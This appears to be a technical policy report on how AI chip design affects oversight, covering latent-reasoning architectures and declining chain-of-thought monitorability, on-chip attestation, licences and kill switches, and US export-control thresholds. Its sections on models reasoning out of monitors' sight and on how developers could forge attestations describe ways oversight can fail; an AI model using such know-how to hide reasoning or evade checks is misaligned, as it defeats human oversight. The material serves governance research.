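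Results so far are promising but mixed. Le and colleagues cite a comparison in which a model with 12 layers, each used twice, scored 34.3 on mathematical word problems, against 29.3 for a model with 24 separate layers. The looped model was slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. A model with four layers, each used six times, scored 4.5 points lower in mathematics than the 24-layer model. Extra passes also bring diminishing returns. Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion weights, scored 58.5% on a common-sense test with 8 passes, 64.7% with 16 and 65.2% with 32. Its speed fell from 726 tokens a second with 8 passes to 201 with 32. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes the gains from additional passes as unreliable.

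Looping also multiplies the computation needed for training, so a fair test has to compare models trained with equal resources. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of Loopie, a mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion weights that runs each layer twice. Loopie clearly outperformed an ordinary model with 30 billion weights that took the same time to train on the same hardware. This suggests that looping is competitive for large models, but it doesn't settle how efficient looped models are to use. Loopie kept pace in training partly because it has fewer layers, which freed up memory for larger batches. In use, its layers do roughly 40% more arithmetic per token than the ordinary model's, though it has a third fewer weights to store.

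There is less evidence on how models that reason entirely in vectors perform on real tasks. In one test on 128 programming problems, a model that refined its reasoning internally before answering took 11.5 seconds on an H100, while one that reasoned in text took 15.2 seconds. The first model used almost twice as much memory, and Le and colleagues note that the answers may have differed in length and quality.

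### Readable reasoning weakens without a new architecture

The evidence on readable reasoning became more worrying during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* argued that this lack of control is reassuring because a model that can't control its written reasoning can't easily hide anything in it. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that better initial training and some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase its control over what it writes. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

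AISI reached a similar conclusion by testing new models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the hardest of these problems would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the hardest that earlier models could solve this way.

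The readability of a model's reasoning therefore depends on more than its architecture. A standard transformer that gets better at reasoning without text needs to write less, even if it runs on the same chips. But *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) shows that developers can make a model easier to monitor by training it specifically to keep its reasoning informative. It isn't yet clear whether the improvement would survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

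Some proposals also rely on keeping the architecture. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that developers can base safety arguments on written reasoning only if the most advanced AIs continue to resemble today's language models, or if another model can translate their internal reasoning into text. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, turns the idea into a draft treaty rule. The United States, China and other countries would maintain monitorable chains of thought. They would also not develop frontier AI with "neuralese" architectures, which reason in a form people can't read, or would at least not give such systems tools or authority over high-stakes decisions.

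Cankaya offers the rule as an illustration, and it would need sharper boundaries. It isn't clear whether a looped model that runs each layer twice would count as neuralese, since an ordinary model with twice as many layers could do as much computation between words. Cankaya's definition of "monitorable" is stricter than a ban on certain architectures. It requires that the AI need its chain of thought to perform its tasks, and that the chain of thought accurately reflect the AI's goals and actions. GPT-6 Astra already fails the first requirement on short mathematics problems.

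### Would today's chips run latent reasoning?

Chips for text-producing transformers would give some protection to readable reasoning if they couldn't run latent reasoning. But for most designs, the technical barrier to running it looks low. No manufacturer has said which of these methods its chips support, so what follows is inferred from how the methods work.

Looped transformers need the least adaptation. A chip that loads its weights from memory could treat a model with two passes as an ordinary model with twice as many layers, at worst by storing each layer twice. Loopie, for example, has the same architecture as Alibaba's Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models apart from the loop, and its developers trained it with existing software. Models that vary the number of passes for each token are harder to run efficiently, because some places in a batch sit idle while others continue. On an H100,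 better scheduling raised the output of two such models by 30–53%. A chip with a rigid sequence of operations might not allow such flexible scheduling.

Limited memory bandwidth may even give designers a reason to use looping. Le and colleagues describe a small model that took 15.6 milliseconds per run on an iPhone 13. When each layer ran twice in succession, the time rose only to 16.0 milliseconds, while a model with twice as many separate layers took 29.0. Repeating the layers probably added so little time because the phone had to fetch each layer's weights only once.

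The incentive would be stronger still for hardwired chips, where every weight takes up silicon. *Looped World Models* (2026) reports that the looped Ouro models match ordinary models with two to three times as many weights. If this held for large models, a looped model as capable as a trillion-weight transformer would need 17 to 25 of Taalas's planned next-generation chips instead of 50. The Ouro models have no more than 2.6 billion weights, so this is a large extrapolation. A manufacturer would also have to build the loop into the chip from the start. Running each layer twice in succession would suit a model split across many cards, because the vector could finish both passes on one card before moving to the next. If the whole model ran twice, the last card would have to send its result back to the first.

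Methods such as COCONUT feed the last layer's output directly back into the first layer, which requires a connection that a text-only chip may lack. A chip that always converts the output into a token couldn't run them. But a hardwired chip that supported probes and learned prefixes could already send out activations and accept vectors as input. If it sent out the last layer's output, an ordinary processor beside it could easily copy that vector back to the input. The model would still have to learn latent reasoning, either before the chip was manufactured or through an adapter.

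A chip that handles only tokens also doesn't guarantee that people can read them. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) proposes an "abstract" chain of thought made entirely of discrete tokens, and suggests that it can match the efficiency of latent reasoning. The chip would process these tokens the same way as any others.

Specialised chips may do more to keep reasoning readable by making text faster and cheaper to generate than by being incompatible with reasoning in vectors. With Llama 3.1 8B, a 10,000-token chain of thought takes at least 48 seconds for a single user on an H100, but only 0.6 seconds at the speed Taalas claims for the HC1. Once text is that fast and cheap, developers have much less to gain by replacing it with vectors. They might still do so if vectors made models more capable, however cheap text became.

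In both cases, lock-in favours the dense transformer that reasons in text because that design is already established, so the effect on safety is accidental. Lock-in impedes sparse models more than latent reasoning. Dense-matrix hardware is a severe obstacle to sparse models even on GPUs, while chips built for today's transformers would probably run many forms of latent reasoning with modest changes.

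## OpenAI's Jalapeño: on-chip controls when AI companies design their own chips

Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI designed for its own data centres, can run new models and architectures, so it does little to lock in today's transformers. It matters more for governance, because most proposals for overseeing AI through hardware depend on features inside the chip and were written mainly with Nvidia's GPUs in mind. Nvidia designs chips that other companies operate, whereas an AI developer that designs and operates its own chips decides which security features they contain and holds the keys used to authenticate their reports.

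### An inference accelerator for OpenAI's own use

OpenAI and Broadcom announced Jalapeño in June (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI designed the architecture, Broadcom turned it into a manufacturable chip and supplied the networking, and the electronics company Celestica worked on the boards and racks. TSMC makes the chip on a 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*.

The design reduces the time and energy spent fetching weights. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists 216 gibibytes of HBM, which the chip can read at 15,400 gigabytes a second, about 4.6 times as fast as an H100. In a GPU, data travel from memory to a core through a complicated shared system. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) explain in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that each group of Jalapeño's cores instead has a short path to its own slice of the HBM. Programmers place each part of the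 weights and the conversation cache in the slice beside the cores that will use it.

TechInsights adds, based on OpenAI's patents, that the arithmetic circuits form a weight-stationary systolic array, a grid of multipliers that holds a block of weights in place while inputs stream through it. Unlike the HC1's weights, these still come from memory, but they travel a shorter distance and each block serves many inputs.

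OpenAI can therefore load one model after another onto the chip. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports tests with gpt-oss 120B, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. Each new family of models needs new kernels, the low-level programs that carry out its operations. With help from OpenAI's own AI models, the team got three models that were not in the original production plan running at high performance within two months. The engineers also ran the computer game Doom on the chip. Shan and colleagues reject press reports that OpenAI tailored the chip to its own models.

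On the three test models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell chips. OpenAI supplied these figures, though Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark runs in its laboratory. They consider Nvidia's newer Rubin a fairer comparison, and estimate that Jalapeño and Rubin produce about the same number of output tokens per dollar.

In late 2026, Jalapeño is only beginning to leave the laboratory. OpenAI planned to start deploying a limited number of systems by the end of the year (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026). Shan and colleagues expect most production to take place at the end of 2027, while Broadcom's chief executive expects full production in early 2028 (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Builds Its Own AI Chip in Latest Challenge to Nvidia*). OpenAI intends to use the chips itself but has left open the possibility of a wider release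 (Roach, *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI's internal use*, 2026). It will still train its models on other companies' hardware.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design AI chips. Google's TPUs include versions for training and for inference. Anthropic trains and runs models on Amazon's chips, Trainium and Inferentia. Shan and colleagues write that Microsoft's and Meta's chip programmes have made little progress despite starting much earlier than OpenAI's. TPUs and Trainium use larger grids of multipliers than Jalapeño, so they may need larger batches or models with suitable dimensions to run efficiently. All these chips load their weights from memory. Anthropic confirmed in August that it was looking into a chip of its own, according to Axios.

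### How a chip can prove what it is running

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposes governing AI with mechanisms inside the chips. It points out that many of the necessary parts are already in wide use. Apple, for example, uses them to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

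The starting point is a private key that identifies the chip. The factory gives each chip its own key during manufacture, usually storing it in microscopic fuses that can be set only once. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone with the certificate can then check that a signature came from that chip, without learning the private key. The mask ROM that holds a hardwired chip's weights would be unsuitable for storing the private key, because every chip made from the same masks would have the same key.

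The key is useless if the owner can install firmware (the chip's basic control software) that signs false statements. Secure boot prevents this. When the chip is turned on, a small program in permanent memory checks that an authorised party signed the firmware. The firmware then checks the next program, and so on. If any check fails, the chip doesn't start.

The chip can now produce an attestation. A verifier sends it a random number, *n*. The chip calculates a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of its firmware *f* and of its workload *w*, which may include both the program and the weights. It signs all three with its private key *k*:

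*s* = Sign<sub>*k*</sub>(*n*, *H*(*f*), *H*(*w*)).

The verifier checks the signature with the public key and compares the two hashes with a list of approved ones. The random number stops the owner from reusing an old report.

Manufacturers also have to be able to fix faulty firmware. The chip should accept only signed updates, and it should record the newest version it has installed so that an attacker can't reinstall an older version that has an authentic signature but a known flaw.

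These controls all fail if someone can physically extract the key or disturb the chip's voltage during a check. Tamper-evident hardware leaves traces that an inspector can find later, while tamper-responsive hardware erases its secrets or disables itself during the attack. CNAS warns that makers of commercial security features don't usually design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip.

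### Operating licences

An operating licence lets a chip work only for a limited time or a limited amount of computation. In CNAS's design, each data centre chip contains a hardened security module that blocks the chip unless its firmware, software and licence are up to date. A regulator could refuse to renew the licence if the owner had obtained the chip illegally or rejected a required inspection. The module needs only the regulator's public key to check a licence, so it can work without a permanent internet connection.

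The research institute RAND described a milder version in 2024. According to Ansari, a GPU with an expired licence would keep running at 1% of its normal performance. The method resembles Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features already in their Intel processors.

Limiting a chip to 1% of its speed would make it hopeless to train a large model, but would be a weak penalty for a very fast inference chip. An HC1 at 1% of its claimed speed would still produce 170 tokens a second for a single user, not far below the 230 that Nvidia reports for an H200 with the same model. A licence for such a chip would have to stop it completely or set a limit in tokens. A licence for a billion tokens would last an HC1 about 16 hours at full speed.

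The circuits need not take up much space. The proposal to put thousands of small security blocks on each chip allows about 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of those in an H100 or 0.75% of those in an HC1. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block is enough once designers add protection against attackers who measure the chip's power consumption or disturb its voltage.

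CNAS assumes that either the manufacturer or a regulator would issue the licences. If Nvidia issued them for its chips, a company other than the operator would have some control over their use. A developer that made its own chips would be issuing licences to itself, so for Jalapeño only a regulator or another outside body could provide that independent control.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

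A licence controls whether a chip runs at all, while flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would also control what it runs. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), on AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website, requires that nobody be able to bypass such a system without destroying the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) turn these conditions into a design in *Interim Report*. They place the AI chip and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a general-purpose chip called the secure processor. All data and instructions to and from the AI chip pass through the secure processor, which can inspect, encrypt, sign or block them. An interlock prevents the AI chip from executing any instruction the secure processor has not approved. If sensors detect an attempt to open the enclosure, the system erases its secrets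 and permanently disables the AI chip, for example by blowing many tiny fuses.

New rules would arrive as firmware updates. The secure processor would accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* authorised parties had signed it, so no single government or company could change the rules. The processor might need an update every three months to keep working. To protect owners from ever stricter rules, Petrie and colleagues would let them return at any time to a permanently approved minimum set of rules, such as a limit on the number of chips that can work together. The design would be open source, and the chip would send no information without its owner's knowledge.

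The sealed enclosure has to let heat out. Petrie and colleagues calculate the temperature difference across a solid copper wall as

Δ*T* = *PL*/(*κA*),

where *P* is the chip's power, *L* the thickness of the wall, *κ* the conductivity of copper and *A* the area of the chip. For a 700-watt chip of 820 square millimetres and a wall 2 centimetres thick, the difference is a little over 42°C, which is manageable. Jalapeño also has a rating of 700 watts, and its main die is about as large. The same wall around an HC1, at 200 watts, would add only about 12°C.

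Inspecting the traffic is harder. Ansari calls the overhead of passing all of a chip's data through another processor an open engineering question. Each Jalapeño chip can exchange up to 800 gigabytes a second with other chips, and the secure processor would have to handle that rate. An HC1 that runs a complete model takes in and sends out little except tokens. At four bytes each, 17,000 tokens a second amount to less than 70 kilobytes a second, which a very cheap processor could inspect. This advantage would shrink for a model large enough to need many hardwired chips, since the chips would also exchange activations.

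FlexHEG could also encrypt a model's weights so that only approved inference chips could decrypt them, which would make the model much harder to steal. This would work for Jalapeño but not for a hardwired chip, whose weights are physically present in the wiring. If someone broke into a hardwired chip's enclosure, the enclosure could disable the chip but couldn't erase the model.

Petrie and colleagues were confident in 2024 that some version was feasible, and described a project to build a demonstration from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 per unit, though it would not meet all the security requirements. According to Ansari, Petrie and others later judged fully automatic enforcement on the chip "unlikely to be feasible", partly because governments would see it as a violation of their sovereignty. Governments may find it easier to accept a system that produces evidence for people to review.

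### Signed workload certificates

A workload certificate is a signed record of what a chip has computed. Petrie and colleagues propose "receipts" of this kind for training. Each secure processor attaches a receipt to every intermediate result, stating how much computation went into it. When a chip combines results *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>m</sub> into a new result *y*, the new receipt states

*C*(*y*) = *c* + *C*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *C*(*x*<sub>m</sub>),

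where *c* is the computation the chip has just performed. If it spends 2 units combining results that cost 3 and 5, the new receipt shows 10. The system must also recognise when two results share an earlier step, or it would count that step twice. The receipt for the finished model gives the total for the whole training run.

Developers could keep most of the details secret. A secure processor could reduce a long record to the statement that a model with a given hash took less than a given amount of computation to train. Receipts might also record which tests a developer ran on the model, or whether its training included reinforcement learning.

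Ansari finds almost no published work on mechanisms for governing inference, but the same idea could be extended to it. A certificate for Jalapeño might state that a particular chip ran a model with a particular hash between two times and produced a certain number of tokens. The chip would have to ensure that nobody replaced the weights in memory after it had hashed them. A hardwired chip's certificate could be simpler. The chip's identity already determines the main weights, so the certificate would only need to add the hash of any adapter and the number of tokens.

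Besides checking signed certificates, inspectors could verify a workload with network taps and replay, which depend less on the chip's own security.

### How close these mechanisms are

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates each mechanism on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working systems or prototypes, and "near-term" ones need only engineering work. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are little more than concepts. The ratings most relevant to on-chip controls are as follows.

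| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Attestation with today's commercial features | Near-term |
| Attestation secure against a hostile state | Requires R&D |
| Workload attestation on AI chips | Requires R&D |
| Hardware-enforced licences and off-switches | Requires R&D |
| Verified claims with FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Training runs that several parties must approve by cryptographic key | Speculative |

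These are one researcher's judgements from published work, and companies may have made more progress in private. Even so, they suggest that a regulator could soon ask a cooperative company for attestations, but that two rival states could not yet rely on them.

Ansari treats Nvidia's H100 as the most relevant existing base because it provides confidential computing on the AI chip itself. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* quotes the standard definition of confidential computing, the protection of data in use by computing in a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". This is a part of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read or alter. Intel and AMD have offered confidential computing on CPUs for years, but most of an AI model's computation runs on the accelerator. The H100 has an identity key in fuses, secure boot and signed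 attestation reports, so it already contains most of the chain a governance system would need.

However, it was a commercial product for protecting cloud customers' data, and it doesn't protect the GPU from physical attack. Ansari, citing a 2024 source, also says its main limitation is that it works on only one GPU at a time. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can now encrypt traffic between GPUs, and VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 system encrypts every connection in a rack and can attest to the rack as a whole.

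### Missing features and undisclosed ones

As far as outsiders can tell, Nvidia's rivals are behind in on-chip confidential computing. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the policy writer elsiejang1, compares the main accelerators and finds it only in Nvidia's. The table combines that comparison with what OpenAI and Taalas have published about their own chips.

| Chip | Documented security features | Confidential computing on the chip |
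|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and successors | Identity key, secure boot, attestation | Yes |
| AMD Instinct | Encrypted link to a protected CPU | No |
| Google TPUv7 | Root of trust, secure boot, protected debugging | No |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | Attestation and isolation by the surrounding server | None documented |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Taalas HC1 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

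Only some of these gaps are confirmed. A Google representative told elsiejang1 at an October 2025 workshop that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, although newer TPUs may. Google runs a service called Private AI Compute on TPUs, according to the forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, so a company can build some protection around a chip that lacks confidential computing. The comparison doesn't discuss Microsoft's chips.

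OpenAI mentioned no security features for Jalapeño in its June announcement or August results, and the slides ServeTheHome describes from OpenAI's August technical talk don't cover them either. The chip may still have them, since companies often keep such details private and the talk was about speed and efficiency. OpenAI has also argued publicly for hardware security. In 2024 it called for AI chips that outsiders could verify cryptographically and for weights that only authorised GPUs could decrypt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, has called for real-time kill switches, constant monitoring and secure execution paths to be built into AI hardware, according to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*.

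Hardwired chips are even less documented. An HC1 sold as a plug-in card would need at least an identity key to be checked remotely, but a buyer can't tell from the published material whether it has one.

A regulator can't rely on a chip feature today if it is missing or undisclosed. If the feature is only undisclosed, the chip's owner could publish the design and submit it to an audit, but adding a missing identity key or secure boot circuit usually requires a new chip.

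### When the developer vouches for itself

An attestation is only as trustworthy as whoever certifies the chip's key. A cloud company running Nvidia's chips can't easily forge one, because Nvidia certifies the keys. A developer that makes its own chips could forge one without breaking into any hardware. It could generate a key on an ordinary computer, certify it as belonging to one of its chips, and use it to sign anything.

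A company that designs its own chip could also add a backdoor to it. Ansari divides attackers into commercial companies, well-resourced groups and states, and associates backdoors inserted at the design stage with states. A company that controls the design would not need a state's resources to add one. Nothing suggests that any of these companies has done so, but a verification system has to work even if one of them is dishonest.

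The number of designs adds to the problem. An inspector who once had to understand chips from Nvidia and a few others would now have to examine those of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and perhaps Anthropic, each in several generations. A year-long audit could be out of date before it ended. OpenAI went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and in August it already had a revised version of Jalapeño in the factory, a second generation deep in development and a third taking shape.

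The software changes even faster. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI more than doubled Jalapeño's output at some settings in less than two weeks. If a verifier had to approve the hash of every kernel, it would either delay such improvements or approve them without much scrutiny. Attesting to the weights and a small security layer that rarely changes, but not the kernels, would be more practical. The verifier would then need another way to confirm that the kernels did nothing forbidden.

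Commercial pressure is also weaker when a company makes chips only for itself. According to elsiejang1, Nvidia began its research on confidential computing because one customer asked for it, and Google's representative said that Google might add the feature to TPUs if demand grew. Jalapeño has no outside buyers to ask for it. OpenAI does have a strong interest in preventing the theft of its weights, which calls for much the same circuits, but a system built for that purpose could assure OpenAI that its chips are secure without assuring anyone else.

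The strongest opposing argument, that a specialised chip has fewer functions and so less to inspect, applies only weakly to Jalapeño. The chip has general-purpose scalar and vector cores as well as matrix circuits. It can run Doom and simulate fluid flow, so it can run many programs that OpenAI never planned for. "Designed for inference" describes what the chip does efficiently, and a verifier shouldn't treat the phrase as proof that it can't train a model at all.

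The argument is much stronger for hardwired chips. An auditor could examine the HC1's common design once and then check only the two layers that change with each new model. Inspectors could also photograph the wiring of a few randomly chosen chips and compare it with the approved design. They would still have to examine the circuits around the model, especially the memory for adapters.

A company that controls the whole system can also add security features quickly. OpenAI designs the chip together with the racks, network and software, so it doesn't have to persuade a supplier or wait for an industry standard. If it added an independent security module to a future generation on Jalapeño's schedule, going from the start of detailed design to large-scale production would take nearly three years, far less than the eight years at the upper end of the estimates Ansari cites. OpenAI would presumably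 control Ho's kill switches, but the same circuit could also accept a regulator's key.

Several measures could make self-designed chips more credible. Outside inspectors could watch the identity keys being created at the factory. Petrie and colleagues prefer to put the secure processor on a separate chip, partly because it is easier to audit and could work with different accelerators, so an independent company could make one for the whole industry. Broadcom might help spread such a standard because it works on Jalapeño and also helps develop Google's TPUs, under an agreement that runs to 2031, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (2026). But Broadcom depends on these companies for much of its revenue, so it could hardly act as the inspector.

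If the secure processor is separate from the AI chip, someone might intercept AI chips before assembly and use them without it. To prevent this, designers would have to pair the two cryptographically, so that the AI chip worked only with its own secure processor. The developer would have to build this pairing into the AI chip, and an auditor would have to confirm that the developer had done so.

### Mixed clusters and sealed enclosures

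Large AI companies will use several kinds of chip for years. Ho told Axios that OpenAI's computing would come from Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras as well as Jalapeño, and Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. As elsiejang1 points out, a model's weights are only as secure as the least secure chip that holds them. A developer could restrict its most sensitive models to protected chips, but this becomes harder as it uses more kinds of chip.

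Mixed clusters also weaken verification. Suppose that 70,000 of a company's 100,000 chips produce reliable certificates. The verifier knows what those chips did, but knows only that the other 30,000 can't have exceeded their maximum speed. Even a few racks could leave a lot of computation unexplained. A full Jalapeño system of 2,048 chips has a peak of 27 × 10<sup>18</sup> four-bit operations a second, so it could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the number in the EU's threshold for training, in a little over four days. Real training would take much longer, because it needs greater precision and never reaches peak speed, and Jalapeño isn't designed for it.

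A compliant chip could block any data without a valid receipt and encrypt its results so that only other compliant chips could use them. This would keep an unverified chip from contributing secretly to a verified workload. It would also prevent honest companies from combining different chips unless the chips' designers agreed on a common format for keys and receipts. No such agreement exists, and the FlexHEG designers would prefer to include a secure processor with every accelerator.

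If the chips have no suitable features, inspectors could seal the equipment around them. Petrie and colleagues consider enclosures the size of a server, with the controls in the network switches or the host processors. They expect these enclosures to be quicker to develop because they don't have to fit one specific chip. For Jalapeño, a natural unit to enclose would be a tray of eight chips or a rack of 128. However, an attacker who opened one enclosure would gain access to every chip inside, and technicians would have to break the seal whenever a chip failed.

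An enclosure of this kind could in principle surround any chip, including one whose maker disclosed nothing. It could record the data going in and out, limit connections to other machines and cut the power, but it couldn't record what the chip computed in between. For a hardwired chip, this would be a minor gap, because the main weights are known and the enclosure could record every adapter loaded. With Jalapeño, the verifier would still need evidence that the outputs came from the declared model.

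## US export limits and the Chip Security Act: do rules written for GPUs cover specialised chips?

Inspectors need legal authority to seal a rack or ask for a certificate, and the most developed law on AI hardware is the US system of export controls. Officials decide which chips need an export licence using a numerical performance test designed with GPUs in mind. A hardwired chip might fall below the test's limits even though it produces text faster than any GPU. Congress is also close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to verify where their chips are. The same test probably determines which chips the Act would cover.

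### How the rules measure a chip

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of goods that need an export licence. AI chips come under entry 3A090. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the bureau's full definitions, which it still relied on when it changed its policy on sales to China in January 2026.

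The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × *M* × *b*.

Here *M* is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, and *b* is the number of bits in the larger input to each multiplication. The formula includes a 2 because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Chips usually run faster on less precise numbers, and multiplying by the bit length corrects for this. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion at 8 bits. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

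The second measure, performance density, is the TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies. Only dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type that factories adopted at around 16 nanometres, count towards the area. This measure makes it harder for a manufacturer to avoid the limits by splitting a large chip into several small ones, since each small chip has a lower TPP but the same density.

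| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density | Licence needed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4,800 or more | Any | All countries |
| a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | All countries |
| b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | China, Russia and a few dozen others |
| b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | China, Russia and a few dozen others |

The worldwide requirement comes from a January 2025 rule that the Commerce Department said four months later it would not enforce. Chips for uses outside data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. Specialised chips can also fall under 3A090, which the bureau says covers ASICs and in-memory processors.

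### An estimate for the HC1

Taalas advertises the HC1's speed in tokens, not operations, so an outsider has to estimate its TPP. The estimate here is unofficial and starts from the claimed speed. Each token requires a multiplication and an addition for each of the model's 8 billion weights. At 17,000 tokens a second for one user, that makes

2 × 8 billion × 17,000 = 272 trillion operations a second.

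If the larger input to each multiplication has 8 bits, the TPP is 272 × 8 = 2,176. The die measures 815 square millimetres, so the density is about 2.7. The chip would then fall narrowly outside paragraph b. It would be covered if its TPP reached 2,400, about 10% more, or its density reached 3.2.

The 8-bit figure is an assumption. The rule uses the bit length of the larger input to each multiplication. The HC1 multiplies weights of 3 or 6 bits by activations, whose precision Taalas hasn't published. If the activations have 16 bits, as is common on GPUs, the TPP would double to 4,352 and exporting the HC1 to China would require a licence.

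The speed is just as uncertain, because the rule is based on the theoretical peak, and a single user's conversation may run far below it. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and a token passes through them one after another. While one layer processes the token, the circuits for the other 31 are idle unless the chip is working on other users' tokens. The design by Liu and colleagues handles up to 216 conversations at once in this way. If the HC1 could process three tokens in different layers at full speed, its score would exceed 4,800. With all 32 layers busy, it would score nearly 70,000, over four times as much as an H100. Limits on power or on access to the conversation cache may rule that out.

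| Assumption | TPP | Density | Paragraph of 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits, 17,000 tokens a second | 1,632 | 2.0 | None |
| 8 bits, 17,000 tokens a second | 2,176 | 2.7 | None |
| 8 bits, 20,000 tokens a second | 2,560 | 3.1 | b |
| 16 bits, 17,000 tokens a second | 4,352 | 5.3 | b |
| 8 bits, three tokens at once | 6,528 | 8.0 | a |

The third row's figure of 20,000 tokens is roughly the rate that the public chatbot displayed when CNX Software asked it to add 2 and 2. Using the speed from one easy question is therefore enough to move the estimate across the threshold.

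It isn't even certain what counts as a multiplication. The design by Liu and colleagues replaces a neuron's 2,880 multiplications with 16. An exporter who counted only the physical multipliers would report less than 1% of the operations a GPU would need for the same result. The bureau wrote its definition on the assumption that a chip multiplies two variable numbers, and gives no guidance for a circuit in which one of them is a constant.

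The bureau uses the highest rate that the manufacturer claims in its brochures. Under a second rule, a foundry such as TSMC must presume that any advanced chip it exports falls under paragraph a. It can rebut this presumption with a data sheet from an approved or authorised designer, or by showing that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, that limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

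The HC1 has 53 billion transistors, so TSMC would need the data sheet, which AMD, now the owner of Taalas, could presumably supply. The presumption based on transistor count suits hardwired chips better than the TPP formula does, because a chip can't hold many weights without many transistors. At the HC1's density, a chip with 30 billion transistors would hold about 4.5 billion weights. A manufacturer could still split a larger model across several chips of that size.

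Taalas's next generation of chips may exceed the main limit. A chip with 20 billion weights that ran at the same speed as the current one would score 5,440 at 8 bits. A company that wanted to sell it in China would have a reason to slow it down or put fewer weights on each chip.

### The H20 and the problem with counting arithmetic

Nvidia has previously designed chips to fit just below the US limits. Under the original rule of October 2022, a chip needed a licence only if it combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and kept selling to China. A year later, the bureau closed this gap with the current paragraphs a and b (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Nvidia then produced the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9.

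The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, which makes it poor for training. But its memory is faster, and a chip generating text for one user spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

| | H100 | H20 | HC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | about 15,800 | 2,368 | about 2,176 (estimate) |
| Performance density | about 19 | 2.9 | about 2.7 (estimate) |
| HBM bandwidth, gigabytes a second | 3,350 | 4,000 | None |
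| Llama 3.1 8B, tokens a second for one user | at most 210 | at most 250 | about 17,000 (claimed) |

The ceilings for the two GPUs assume 16-bit weights and would be about four times as high with 4-bit weights. The H20 still beats the H100 at this task, though the H20's score is a seventh of the H100's. The HC1 has nearly the same score as the H20 and is many times faster than both GPUs, but only with one small model.

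In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security later included memory bandwidth in a published rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under this rule, officials consider applications to export chips to China case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. They start from a presumption of denial for chips that don't meet both limits. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both.

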